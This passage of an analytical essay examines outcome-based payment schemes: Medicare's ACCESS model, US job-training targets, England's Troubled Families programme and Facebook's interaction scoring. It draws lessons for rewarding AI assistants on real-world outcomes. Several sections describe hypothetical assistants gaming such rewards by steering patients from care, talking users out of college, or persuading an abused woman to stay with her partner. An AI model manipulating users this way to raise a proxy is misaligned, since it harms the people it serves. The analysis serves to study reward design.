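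Companies could still select patients at the start. If a company doesn't submit a patient's baseline within 60 days, CMS removes the patient from the company's list. A company could therefore look at a patient's readings and drop an unpromising patient by not submitting the baseline. CMS could detect this by comparing the patients removed at this stage with those who stay. Companies can also advertise directly to the people they would like to enrol, a form of selection familiar from employment programmes.

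CMS uses improvement targets partly so that companies won't avoid people who are far from a healthy level. For blood pressure, these targets may make such people more attractive to companies. Under the same assumptions as before, a patient who starts at 180 has about a 40% chance of showing a 15-point fall without treatment, twice the chance of someone who starts at 160. Patients just above the control target are attractive too, because a reading of 132 needs to fall by only 3 points.

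Companies have the most reason to avoid people with several conditions. In the early heart and metabolic track, a slim person with high blood pressure and normal cholesterol has to lower their blood pressure and avoid gaining much weight. An obese person with high blood pressure and high cholesterol has to lower their weight, blood pressure and cholesterol. The company can receive at most $360 for either patient in the first year. CMS requires companies to treat every qualifying condition in a track and strictly limits their reasons for dropping patients, but even with these rules, someone with three problems is less profitable than someone with one.

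### Reaching the target at the patient's expense

None of these safeguards would stop a company from meeting a target in a way that harms the patient. The blood pressure target has no lower limit, so a patient at 98 counts as much as one at 128. Too much medication can make older people dizzy when they stand up, and a fall can do them more harm than moderately high blood pressure would have done that year. Similarly, a 75-year-old who loses 5% of their weight through illness or eating too little meets the same weight target as one who loses it by taking up swimming.

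CMS excludes some of the people most at risk, including frail patients aged 81 or over, and requires every company to have a doctor responsible for its care. It also monitors patients' records for signs of excessive treatment and can remove companies that persistently overtreat. These checks have to counteract payment rules that reward a lower blood pressure reading regardless of any harm to the patient. Setting a minimum blood pressure or penalising falls would make the reward itself reflect some of that harm.

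A second payment adjustment could also lead a chatbot to steer patients. CMS pays a company less if more than 10% of its patients receive certain overlapping services from other Medicare providers, to avoid paying twice for the same care. In the pain track, one of those services is a first assessment by a physiotherapist, so a chatbot trained to maximise the company's income might talk people out of seeing one, much as the booking model trained by Williams and colleagues talked users out of their plans. This incentive is weaker than the one from health targets because CMS limits the reduction to 25% of the full payment and applies only the larger of the two adjustments.

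### The programme in late 2026

By April, CMS had accepted more than 150 organisations for the launch, most of which had never treated Medicare patients before, according to PALTmed (2026), an association of long-term care doctors. By September the number was 160. Payerchin reports that private insurers and other health plans covering 165 million people have also pledged to adopt similar payment methods. Any weakness in the rules could therefore spread beyond Medicare. In November, Medicare was sending patients letters about the programme, according to *CMS is spreading the word on ACCESS* (2026), a notice from NCPA, an association of community pharmacists that was advertising its own ACCESS scheme to members.

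CMS is expanding the programme before it has any results. *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the agency will add tracks for heart failure, chronic lung disease, substance use disorders and quitting tobacco, and will pay for longer treatment of the conditions that cause chronic pain. The new tracks start on 1 April 2027, according to ICT&health's *Medicare expands payment for technology-supported care*.

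Companies cannot submit final results for the earliest patients until January 2027 for pain, depression and anxiety, and April 2027 for the heart and metabolic tracks. These first results will probably look too good, because companies can immediately report patients who have reached the targets but have an incentive to delay reporting the others. For patients who joined on the first day, they can wait until early September 2027.

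## Job training and family support paid by official records

ACCESS has no results yet, but governments were paying for recorded outcomes long before it began. The US Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 rewarded local agencies when their trainees found work. England's Troubled Families programme, launched in 2012, paid councils when families with serious problems sent their children to school, stopped offending or found jobs. Researchers later compared people in each programme with similar people outside it and found far smaller effects than the recorded successes suggested.

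### Setting a fair target

More than 620 agencies ran training under the US act, offering poor and unemployed people classroom courses, subsidised jobs with private employers and help looking for work. Congress wanted the agencies to increase trainees' earnings, but measuring how much the training itself raised earnings is expensive. One controlled study of 16 agencies took seven years and cost over $21 million, according to Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*.

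The Department of Labor therefore used simpler measures, such as the share of trainees who had a job on the day they left the programme and the average hourly wage of those who did. Between 1988 and 1992, it moved to measures taken 13 weeks after people left. In most states, staff of the agency being scored collected the results by phoning former trainees, so employment was an objective indicator but had no external verification.

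The department adjusted each agency's target to avoid penalising agencies in poor areas. *The JTPA Incentive System* (Courty and Marschke, 2011) describes the calculation for the 1987 employment rate target. The target started at 62.4%, which about three quarters of agencies could expect to beat. It then fell by 0.62 points for each percentage point by which local unemployment exceeded the average across agencies, and by 0.28 points for each percentage point by which the share of trainees on welfare exceeded the average. An agency with unemployment 0.8 points above average, a share of trainees on welfare 5.2 points above average, and everything else average had a target of 60.5%.

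The adjustment covered broad groups but left out people's work histories. An agency got the same allowance for a woman on welfare who had lost her job last month as for one who had not worked in ten years, so it could still raise its score by picking the first. Because the targets were averages, an agency short of promising applicants could also protect its score by training fewer people and leaving money unspent. Mississippi responded by reserving part of its awards for agencies that spent at least 85% of their budgets.

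Awards averaged about 7% of an agency's budget. Courty and Marschke found little evidence that managers paid them out as bonuses, but success also brought public recognition, and local mayors liked to boast about it. Together, the money and recognition were apparently enough to change what agencies did.

### Choosing the day that counts

Under an earlier training programme, agencies kept some unsuccessful trainees enrolled for two or three years after last seeing them, because only people who had formally left counted towards the results. The new rules required agencies to remove anyone who had received no training for 90 days.

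This gave agencies three months in which to choose when to report each trainee. If a trainee had a job when training ended, the agency typically reported them that day. If they found one during the next 90 days, it reported them as soon as they started work, and if they found none, it reported them on the last day allowed. Courty and Marschke report that agencies' employment rates would have been about 20% lower if they had reported everyone on the final day of training.

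Some of this could be innocent, because an agency might spend those 90 days helping people look for work. The timing of removals at the end of the financial year is harder to excuse. Suppose that an agency has a target of 64%, that 650 of its 1,000 leavers have found jobs, and that another 30 unemployed people are still enrolled. Removing them now would lower its rate to 63.1% and lose the award, so it does better to keep them until next year. With 700 successes it could remove them and still meet the target. With 500 it has already missed the target, so it does better to remove them now and keep them out of next year's rate. Agencies largely followed this pattern, removing their unemployed trainees sooner when they were well above or well below the target.

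*An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (Courty and Marschke, 2004) concluded that this strategic reporting undermined the programme's real goal. The agencies that did it most had the smallest earnings gains per trainee, perhaps because staff spent time tracking dates instead of training people. Poor training might also have led to more strategic reporting, since an agency that trains people badly has more unemployed trainees to hide.

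Measuring employment 13 weeks after people left the program gave agencies less control over the result, but they still knew the date. In early 1994, Courty and Marschke surveyed the agencies from the controlled study. Of the 11 that answered a question about this period, nine said their staff had begun tracking people until week 13. One agency phoned them in weeks 2, 6, 10 and 13. Some agencies provided childcare, transport or clothing allowances, and some pressed employers to keep people on. The help and the phone calls stopped after week 13.

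Childcare helps a working parent whatever the agency's reason for providing it, so the measure partly succeeded here. But a parent who needs childcare in week 13 probably still needs it in week 14. Courty and Marschke suggest measuring employment on a random day within a long window, which would give agencies a reason to keep people in work throughout.

The law that replaced the act in 2000 extended the follow-up to six months. It also added satisfaction surveys and a comparison of earnings before and after the programme. The comparison has the same weakness as the ACCESS baselines, because people tend to seek training just after their earnings have dipped, and some of their earnings would have recovered without it.

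### Picking the easy cases

Many critics expected agencies to choose applicants who would soon find work without help. In Tennessee in 1987, 70.7% of trainees found jobs. *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2002), a review of the research, reports that one statistical model predicted only 61.6% would have found jobs if eligible people had joined at random.

Agencies were responsible for only part of that difference. Some eligible people had never heard of the programme, and others already had steady, badly paid jobs and didn't apply. *Lessons for Advancing Future Performance Standards Systems* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2011) concludes that people's own choices and lack of information explain more of the differences in who took part than agencies' decisions do.

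Better evidence of selection comes from the stage between acceptance and enrolment, where staff had the most influence. Black applicants, people who had not finished high school, those from poorer families and those without recent work were less likely to reach enrolment after being accepted. But staff in Corpus Christi, Texas, favoured applicants with lower predicted earnings, even though the targets encouraged the opposite, apparently because they wanted to help the people in most need.

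Barnow and Smith (2004), in *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs*, found that performance systems had made programmes selective about whom they enrolled. Smith also co-wrote the 2011 conclusions that the problem was overstated. Both can be right if selection happened but did little economic damage, as the controlled study suggests. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011), in *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?*, found that training added about $800 to most women's earnings over 18 months, whether they were likely to earn a little or a lot. The exception was the bottom fifth, who earned nothing with or without training. This estimate assumes that training doesn't change how people rank by earnings, which nobody can check directly.

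If an easy case and a hard case would each gain $800 from training, an agency that picks the easy one does the same amount of good and gets a better score. The harm is mainly that this is unfair and misleads anyone who uses the score to judge the training.

### Scores compared with real gains

In the controlled study, about 20,000 applicants were randomly assigned either to be allowed into the programme or to be kept out for 18 months. The effects on employment were small, under four percentage points for most of the groups that Heckman and colleagues examined.

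For their 2002 analysis, they divided the adults into 43 overlapping groups by characteristics such as age, education, work history and local agency. They used the random assignment to estimate how much each group gained from the programme. They also calculated how well each group's trainees would have scored on the official measures. If those measures were good proxies, groups with higher scores should have gained more.

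The table shows the results for earnings over 30 months. Each percentage is the share of the variation in gains that a measure explains.

| Official measure | Women with higher scores gained | Men with higher scores gained |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage on leaving | Less (4%) | Less (2%) |
| Employment on leaving | Less (1%) | More (1%) |
| Weekly earnings after 13 weeks | Less (0.3%) | Less (1%) |
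| Employment after 13 weeks | Less (0.2%) | More (8%) |

None of these relationships was statistically significant at the usual 5% level, although the last one for men came close. If we include gains in employment and gains over 18 months, 20 of the 32 relationships were in the wrong direction. The strongest relationship was among women, where groups with higher wages on leaving had smaller gains in employment.

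One likely reason is that people who earn well after a course were often employable before it. Another is that good training can lead to more study. Someone who goes on to a nursing qualification is earning little after 13 weeks, so she looks like a failure, though she may be the programme's best result ten years later.

The study was less precise than its size suggests. For women on welfare, the estimated gain in earnings over 30 months was $3,624, with a standard error of $1,631, and the estimates for many groups were less certain. With so much noise, even a useful measure would explain only a small share of the variation. The results are therefore a reason not to assume a strong link, but weaker evidence that no link exists. However, Heckman and colleagues also reviewed five other studies, which were mostly discouraging too. The most favourable involved a programme that trained welfare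 recipients for a single occupation, home care. Short-term employment may be a better guide when everyone starts from a similar position and receives similar help, but people who ask an assistant for career advice differ far more.

### England's 99% success rate

The Troubled Families programme followed the 2011 riots. It had a budget of £448 million for about 120,000 families, who the government said were costing taxpayers £9 billion a year, according to *The trouble with the Troubled Families Programme* by the National Institute of Economic and Social Research (NIESR). NIESR later helped evaluate the programme. All 152 of England's upper-tier councils took part and could receive up to £4,000 per family, as CIPFA's *No benefit from Troubled Families programme* (2016) reports.

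Councils received part of this money only after a family met the government's criteria in one of two ways. The first required every child to have fewer than three exclusions from school and less than 15% unauthorised absence over three terms. If the family had a record of antisocial behaviour or youth crime, antisocial behaviour also had to fall by 60% and youth crime by a third over six months. The second required an adult to leave out-of-work benefits and stay in a job for six months, and a council could claim for this even if the children were still missing school.

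The government called families who met the criteria "turned around". By 2015 it claimed almost complete success (Mills 2016, blog post), which many commentators thought too good to be true. The official count was 116,654 of 117,910 families, or 98.9%.

A figure like that can be accurate and still be almost no evidence of what the help achieved. Suppose a family in difficulty has a 40% chance of meeting the criteria in any six-month period without the programme, and the programme raises this to 43%. Suppose also that a council can claim payment as soon as a family qualifies, even if the family later slips back.

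| Families out of 1,000 who have qualified | Without the programme | With the programme | Attributable to the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| After six months | 400 | 430 | 30 |
| After three years | 953 | 966 | 13 |

After three years, the council can accurately report a success rate of 97%, but 953 of the 966 successful families would have qualified by then without the programme. Waiting longer raises the reported success rate but shrinks the change attributable to the programme, because the comparison families catch up. The example treats each six-month period as independent, which overstates the chances that families with long-standing problems will qualify. It shows that the success rate could not have revealed whether the programme worked, not that the programme failed.

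### Testing the claim

In October 2016, the government published an independent evaluation, *National Evaluation of the Troubled Families Programme* (Bewley, George and colleagues, 2016), which used national administrative records to compare families in the programme with similar families outside it. NIESR reports no consistent evidence of a significant or systematic effect on employment, benefits, school attendance or child welfare. Most estimates were statistically insignificant, with a few positive and negative exceptions (Local Government Lawyer, *Troubled Families programme had "no impact" on outcomes*). Many families had improved, but "similar changes were observed for comparable non-participants", according to the evaluators, quoted in Community Care's *Troubled Families scheme ‘had no significant impact’* (2016).

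Purdon and Bryson (2016), in *Evaluation of the Troubled Families Programme*, analysed a separate survey of families. They also found little difference in behaviour, but people in the programme were more likely to feel that their worst problems were behind them and to be positive about the future. The survey can't show whether the support workers made people feel helped without changing their lives, as a soothing chatbot might, or whether this confidence comes before changes that official records pick up later. If the changes do come later, the confidence is still worth something to a worried parent in the meantime.

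Louise Casey, who had led the programme, complained to a parliamentary committee that the evaluation's researchers had not been open enough in public about the limits of their data. The data were indeed limited, covering only some councils and following families for only 12 to 18 months. The researchers could not assign families at random, and other services may have been helping the comparison families. The finding of no clear advantage is therefore relative to whatever those families were getting, which is a tougher comparison than no help.

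There was also evidence that the programme had changed how councils ran their services. If families outside the programme benefited from those changes, the comparison would have missed some of the programme's benefit. Even so, an imperfect comparison is stronger evidence than the 99% success rate, which had no comparison at all. The report was also late. In *Troubled Families takeaways*, Rutter praises the government for commissioning a rigorous evaluation but notes accusations that officials were suppressing inconvenient results. A developer that had spent years training an assistant on payroll entries might also be reluctant to publish a null result.

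The programme's second phase began in 2015, covered a wider range of problems and had a stronger evaluation. In 2019, the government reported that 1.7% of children in the programme were in care about two years after joining, compared with 2.5% in a matched group. Among adults, 1.2% received prison sentences, compared with 1.6% in the matched group. These comparisons were not randomised either, so differences between the families could explain part of the gaps.

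If the figures are right, the programme kept about eight children in every thousand out of care, a substantial benefit for an outcome so serious and expensive. Payment by gross outcome would still have been far too high. A council paid for each child not in care would have claimed for 983 children in every thousand, although the programme had changed the outcome for only about eight.

### What a payroll entry leaves out

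Even a reliable estimate of how many extra people are in work would not show whether they are better off. A record that someone is on a payroll leaves out their wage and hours. The US targets included wages, but an average hourly wage can't distinguish someone who wants to work 15 hours a week from someone who needs 40 and can only get 15.

An employment record also doesn't show whether the job suits the person. Courty and Marschke argue that the early US measures encouraged "quick fixes", in which agencies put people into jobs that would last until the measurement date, whether or not the jobs suited them. Nor does the record show what people give up to work. A father who takes evening shifts may have to pay someone else to put his children to bed. A woman who gives up work to look after her dying mother counts as a failure, although she might make the same choice again.

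The best argument for using employment anyway is that losing a job seems to hurt people much more than the lost income alone would. A 1998 study by the economists Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann followed working-age German men from 1984 to 1989. Men who became unemployed were much less satisfied with their lives than before, and the fall in income explained only a small part of this. Because the study compared the same men over time, the result can't be just an effect of unhappy people being more likely to lose their jobs. A developer that measured only income would therefore undervalue help with finding work.

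But the harm of unemployment may come partly from being an unemployed person in a society that expects people to work. In 2014, Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that unemployed Germans became more satisfied with life when they retired, although they still had no job. People who retired from a job showed no similar rise. If the harm does come partly from being seen as unemployed, getting a job is one way to relieve it, and becoming a student or a recognised carer might be another, but an assistant rewarded on payroll records would get no credit for helping someone become either.

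Bad jobs further weaken the case for rewarding employment. In 2018, Tarani Chandola and Nan Zhang reported on 1,116 British adults who had been unemployed. Those who moved into poor-quality work had worse biological signs of chronic stress than those who stayed unemployed, while those who found good jobs had better mental health. People weren't assigned to jobs at random, so the study can't prove that the jobs caused the stress. Still, it is a good reason to doubt that any job is better than none, which is the assumption that would justify rewarding an assistant for pressuring the hypothetical unemployed user into taking the first offer.

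A developer could improve the indicator by adding pay, hours and whether the person is still employed after six months. The developer would still need an independent survey to find out whether people wanted the job.

### From agencies to assistants

Some of the gaming in these programmes depended on powers that an assistant would not normally have. The US agencies decided when each person left the programme, gathered the results themselves and could spend money on keeping people in work for 13 weeks. A developer could prevent much of this gaming by taking employment data from a payroll register on a random day. An assistant could still talk a user out of returning to college, or into staying in a miserable job, because either would make the user more likely to be recorded as employed on almost any day within the window.

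An assistant's developer can also better measure the change its product causes. It can randomly give users one of two versions and compare how many are later employed, without denying anyone help. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in employment from 40% to 43%, it would need about 4,200 job-seeking users for each version. A large company could run a test of that size if enough users agreed to share their payroll data. The test could show which version gets more people into work, but not which of its thousands of replies were responsible, so it is better suited to choosing between finished versions than to training one.

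Rewarding outcomes could change an assistant's behaviour more than it changed an agency's. An award to a whole agency gave each caseworker only a weak personal incentive, and in Corpus Christi the staff's wish to help the neediest outweighed it. Training changes an assistant's behaviour directly, so any motive that offset the reward would have to come from other parts of its training. Agencies also had to work out how to improve their scores, whereas training reinforces any behaviour that raises the score, even if nobody has noticed how it does so.

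A developer can't establish in advance that payroll entries will be a safe reward by showing that they correlated with good advice in the past, because the correlation may weaken once the entries are rewarded. In *A General Test of Gaming*, Courty and Marschke propose comparing the correlation between a measure and the true goal before and after people start being rewarded for the measure. If the correlation falls, people have probably found ways to raise the measure that don't serve the goal. Courty and Marschke found evidence of such a fall in data from a public organisation.

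Governments have usually discovered these problems only after introducing the rewards. Koning and Heinrich (2013) report that performance contracts in welfare-to-work schemes often raised measured results but also caused distortions, and that some governments went back to fixed payments. Others have kept revising their measures. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) Core Program Performance Accountability Assessment* (2026) indicates that the US still holds its training programmes accountable for performance.

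A developer could also collect employment data without training on them. If it trained the assistant in some other way and used payroll records only for an occasional randomised check, training would not directly reward the assistant for influencing those records. This protection would weaken with use, because a developer that keeps discarding versions with poor payroll results is selecting for good results, and will eventually favour a version that achieves them without helping users.

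## Facebook's count of meaningful interactions and other measures of relationships

Employers report wages to a tax office, but there is no comparable record of friendships. A developer that wanted to reward an assistant for improving users' relationships would have to count something related, such as messages, meetings or marriages. Facebook began using a measure of this kind on a very large scale in January 2018, when it started ranking News Feed posts by how much interaction between people they were likely to produce.

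### Thirty points for a comment

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, justified the change by its effect on wellbeing. He wrote that when people use social media to connect with those they care about, we can "feel more connected and less lonely" (GBH, *Facebook rolls out new plan for news feed*, 2018). Two company researchers had set out the evidence a month earlier in *Hard Questions* (Ginsberg and Burke, 2017). In one experiment, students who read Facebook for ten minutes ended the day in a worse mood than students who posted or talked to friends there. In another study, people who sent or received more messages and comments reported improvements in loneliness and depression, especially if they were talking to close friends.

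The company also had a commercial reason. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen during 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports this from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked in 2021.

In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018) explained that Facebook would predict which posts each user might want to discuss with friends and show those posts higher. Facebook would also prioritize posts from friends and family over those from publishers and businesses. The leaked documents show the points Facebook gave each kind of interaction.

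| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 in one report; 5, or 30 if "significant", in another |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it had at least about five different words. According to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Facebook could then multiply the total by 0.5 if the two people only belonged to the same group, or by 0.3 if they were strangers. In simplified form, the expected score of a post for one viewer is:

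score = c × Σ pₖvₖ

Here pₖ is the predicted chance of each kind of interaction, vₖ is its points, and c is the multiplier for closeness. Suppose a viewer has a 40% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance of writing a long comment on it. If interactions between friends count in full, the photo scores (0.4 × 1) + (0.01 × 30) = 0.7. The same viewer has a 5% chance of liking a stranger's post about immigration and a 10% chance of writing a long comment on it. That post scores 0.3 × (0.05 × 1 + 0.1 × 30), or about 0.9, so it appears above the photo. These probabilities are invented, and the real feed used thousands of other signals.

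Facebook chose the weights in just over a month. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries, who said that who they interacted with mattered more than the type of interaction. But some types of interaction earn 30 times as many points as others, while interacting with a stranger reduces the score by only 70%. One likely reason is that staff also used experiments on how much likes, comments and reactions led people to post more, which the company needed them to do.

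### Quarrels count as conversation

In most of the interactions, a person had read the post and written a genuine reply. Some people faked them by writing comments such as "." to push a post up the feed. Facebook gave these comments 15 times the weight of a like until it stopped counting them in 2020, according to *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021).

Facebook's count gave an insulting comment as many points as a kind one. In the notation used earlier for assistants, a post changes what people feel (B), which leads them to comment (D), and the comment is the indicator (I). Facebook said the outcome it wanted was closer relationships (O), but the count doesn't depend on them. The system could therefore raise the count by showing people posts they would argue about.

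In autumn 2018, Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that a BuzzFeed list mocking things white people say had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them attacks on BuzzFeed or arguments about race, while its posts about animals and self-care struggled. A Facebook researcher then found that links with more negative comments got more clicks, for BuzzFeed and across 13 other popular publishers and sites.

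Publishers and politicians could see which posts spread and write more like them. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking. Parties may prefer to blame Facebook for their own choices, but staff reported similar complaints from Spain, Taiwan and India. Facebook's data scientists also found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

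Facebook staff argued for years about the angry-face reaction, which was more frequent on misinformation and other low-quality posts. The company cut the reaction's weight in stages, to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and were as active as before. This change probably solved only a small part of the problem. People clicked the angry face 429 million times a week and the like button 63 billion times, so even at five points each, angry faces earned about a thirtieth as many points as likes. A long, furious comment also earned far more points than an angry face.

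In 2020, staff proposed a broader fix, to stop favouring posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares. According to the employee who presented it, Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea but not to launch it if it substantially reduced the count of meaningful interactions. The company was judging a correction to the count by its effect on that same count, and a developer would make the same mistake if it judged safety fixes by their effect on an assistant's reward.

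### What Facebook said in its defence

Facebook replied in an internal memo, *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, that research on wellbeing had largely motivated the change, and that one platform's ranking cannot explain divisions across society. It pointed out that polarisation in the United States began rising decades before social media, and has fallen in some countries where social media is popular. Zuckerberg argued in a public note, reprinted in GoLocalProv's *Zuckerberg on Devastating Facebook Outage, Whistleblower Report, and More*, that a company that put profit first would not have made a change it expected to reduce time spent on Facebook.

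The memo is persuasive about national politics, but a feed could reward quarrels without changing how divided a country is. Zuckerberg's argument is harder to assess because Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Facebook had predicted, while Metz cites a 2019 internal note that lists time spent looking at the feed among the things that rose. Even if Facebook had good intentions, they would not make the count a better measure of friendship.

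The original research didn't test whether the link between comments and wellbeing holds once comments are rewarded. As with payroll entries, the link may weaken. Users did find content from close connections more meaningful, but in surveys during the summer of 2018, many said their feeds had got worse.

Facebook had a better test. In one set of experiments, it showed some people more often in the feeds of randomly chosen friends, then stopped and checked whether each pair kept communicating. This measures whether Facebook caused a change that lasts after the extra exposure ends. Merrill and Oremus report the researcher's hypothesis that Facebook could bring people closer, but they don't report a result. Even in this test, two people who kept arguing would count as a success.

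A US court found in 2025 that Americans spend only 17% of their time on Facebook viewing content from friends, according to SpaceDaily. The court found that users' preferences had caused the shift from friends' content towards strangers' videos, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC’s Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms* (2025).

### Other records of a relationship

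Psychologists usually define loneliness as a gap between the relationships a person has and the ones they want. Two people may each spend five hours a week with friends, but one is content and the other would like fifteen. An outside record can at best capture the five hours, not what either person wants, so even a complete record of contact would measure loneliness imperfectly.

The available records are also easy to raise without bringing anyone closer.

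| Measure | Who or what could raise it |
|---|---|
| Marital status | A couple who put off a divorce |
| Number of contacts | A user who adds acquaintances to an address book |
| Conversation detected by a phone | A television, or perhaps an assistant that speaks aloud |
| Time with people in person | A user who overstates it, or a long shift behind a shop counter |
| Confirmation by the other person | A friend who is too polite to say no |

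*Marital status* has the best external verification, because a public register records it. But it changes so rarely that it would provide almost no evidence about an assistant's advice. It is also a crude measure of whether people have company: in *A longitudinal analysis of loneliness, social isolation and falls amongst older people*, about 22% of those without a spouse or partner lived with somebody else. And a register does not record whether a marriage is happy. In 2008, Julianne Holt-Lunstad and colleagues monitored the blood pressure of 204 married and 99 single adults, and found that single people had lower blood pressure than people in unhappy marriages.

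The *number of contacts* can come from an address book, or from a phone that detects nearby devices by Bluetooth. The review *Loneliness and Social Isolation Detection Using Passive Sensing Techniques* describes one study in which people tended to feel lonelier when more devices were around them, possibly because they were alone in a crowd. Another study found no relationship. The number of messages may be a worse measure. Haucke, Heinzel and Liu (2025), in *Objective risk and protective factors for momentary and daily loneliness*, found that loneliness was about three points out of 100 higher for each standard deviation increase in the use of messaging apps. Loneliness may lead people to send more messages, so this doesn't prove that messaging does harm, but a rising message count could mean that a user's life is getting worse.

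A phone's microphone can detect conversation. *Modeling social interaction dynamics measured with smartphone sensors* (Elmer and Lodder, 2022) analysed ten weeks of such data from 45 students, whose phones registered an average of 27 conversations a day, each lasting about ten minutes. Loneliness was not clearly related to how often or how long students talked, except that students who felt they lacked a circle of friends had shorter conversations. With only 45 people, the study could easily have missed a modest relationship. A sample of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a simple correlation only if the correlation is about 0.4.

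The sensor also makes mistakes. In an earlier check of the method, 14% of the conversations it detected were missing from people's own reports, partly because it mistook sounds such as television for talk. It was hard to get any data from older people living alone, who might benefit most. *Feasibility of Using a Wearable Device to Identify Loneliness Among Older Adults* was meant to compare recorded conversation with loneliness, but there were too few matching records to do it.

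*Time with people in person* looks somewhat more promising. In an exploratory analysis of data from Germany, Haucke and colleagues found that more in-person contact was associated with less loneliness. But their sample was unusual, since they recruited people during the pandemic who were at least occasionally lonely and somewhat distressed. Contact time was also self-reported, so it was not an objective indicator in this study.

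People's answers about how they spend their time also depend on how the options are worded. In *Quality over Quantity*, researchers prompted people during the day to say what they were doing, and the options included "socializing" and "eating/drinking". Someone having dinner with a friend could reasonably choose either.

*Confirmation by the other person* comes closest to measuring a relationship, since it covers both sides. People often misjudge how the other person feels. In 2016, Abdullah Almaatouq and co-authors asked 84 students on one course to rate how close they were to each other. The students expected 94% of their friendships to be mutual, but only 53% were. Asking the other person would therefore add information. The answer would still be a subjective rating, though, and a friend who learned that it affected a score might rate the friendship too generously. Confirmation works better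 for facts, such as whether two brothers met for lunch, than for closeness.

A developer could combine many signals instead. Haucke and colleagues cite a system that used phones, watches and rings to detect loneliness with up to 82% accuracy. But such systems learn from questionnaires. *Identifying Behavioral Phenotypes of Loneliness and Social Isolation with Passive Sensing*, for example, describes a model trained to sort 160 students by their scores on a standard loneliness scale. The sensors are therefore used to estimate answers that a developer could ask for directly. They might help with people who are ashamed to admit they are lonely, but an assistant rewarded based on the estimate could raise its reward by changing when people pick up their phones.

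### Two weeks without ChatGPT

The best evidence that assistants affect relationships is self-reported. In the trial published in November 2026, Zhao and colleagues paid 625 American ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants, randomly assigning 306 to stop for two weeks and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 assistant websites and checked whether people had sent messages to ChatGPT from any device.

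The table gives the average difference between the two-week group and the one-day group, in standard deviations.

| Self-reported outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 |
| Loneliness two weeks afterwards | −0.16 |
| Social support | +0.10 |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 (not statistically significant) |
| Daily time spent socialising | +0.13 (not statistically significant) |

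The gap in time spent socialising grew significantly as the days went by. Time spent working, mood and general wellbeing didn't change detectably. The effect on any one person was small, since a fall of 0.10 standard deviations in loneliness would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 46th.

Participants mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of them. About 80% had used AI for social purposes at least once, but only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. The researchers asked the two-week group what had changed. In 7.7% of the responses, participants mentioned turning to other people for help they would have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes. In another 42.3%, they reported little or no change.

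People in the two-week group knew they had given up AI and may have expected to feel more sociable. No sensor data or reports from friends confirmed that they were. The researchers had the comparison group give up AI for a day, partly to reduce such expectations, but a day without AI is very different from two weeks without it. A month after the trial began, the two-week group reported spending much less time on AI than the comparison group did, while usage data from the 326 people who shared it showed no significant difference. This comparison is imprecise, but it is some reason for caution about the other self-reports.

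People also dropped out at different rates, with 14% of the two-week group and 26% of the one-day group gone by the end. The researchers had designed the trial to detect effects of at least 0.3, and the difference of 0.10 only just reached significance, so the true difference could easily be somewhat larger or smaller. The effect persisted, which makes it more credible, although fewer people answered the later survey.

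If the effect is real, an assistant can change someone's social life without discussing it. Suppose a man asks an assistant how to make his mother's lentil soup, gets a good recipe and gives it the top rating. Without the assistant, he would have phoned his mother and talked with her for twenty minutes. His rating doesn't reflect the lost call, and a judge who checks the conversation for flattery or bad advice wouldn't notice it either, because nothing is wrong with the reply. Trials that compare a warm AI with a cold one would also miss it, since both could supply the recipe.

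This is a strong argument for measuring something beyond the conversation, but a weaker one for training on it. A developer would need about 1,570 users per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.10 standard deviations between two versions of an assistant. But the difference between two versions would probably be much smaller than the difference between having an assistant and not having one. Detecting a difference of 0.02 would take about 39,000 users per version and, as with payroll data, the developer still would not learn which replies were responsible.

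An assistant rewarded for increasing users' contact with other people might also learn to withhold a recipe from a man and tell him to call his mother. He might welcome the suggestion, but if it refused medical advice to someone with an embarrassing rash and no close friends, that person would be left without help. Zhao and colleagues suggest designing assistants to support contact between people, and accept that giving up AI entirely is neither practical nor desirable for most users.

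The researchers also examined why loneliness fell. More time spent socialising after one week accounted for about 0.025 standard deviations of the reduction, and greater satisfaction with social interactions accounted for about 0.054. These analyses were exploratory, and the researchers could not randomise how satisfied people were. But if the estimates are roughly right, a reward for hours of contact would capture the smaller part of the benefit.

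### When more contact does harm

Suppose a woman lives with a partner who belittles her, and she asks an assistant whether to leave him. She spends about 28 hours a week with him. If she moves out, she might see her sister for six hours a week and otherwise be alone for some months. Her weekly contact time would fall by 22 hours, and she might lose friends she shared with him. If they are married, her marital status would eventually change too. An assistant rewarded by any of these measures would get a higher reward for persuading her to stay. Because the assistant caused her to stay, the full difference would count as attributable change.

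Asking the other person to confirm could make this worse. Her partner might describe the relationship as excellent, and he might learn from the request that she had been asking for advice.

Ginsberg and Burke wrote that seeing an ex-partner's activities can make it harder to recover from a breakup, and described a Facebook tool that lets people see less of an ex. Judged by a simple count of interactions, the tool would have been a failure. A new father who is exhausted by visitors, or someone who has stopped seeing the friends they used to drink with, also has good reason to want less company for a while.

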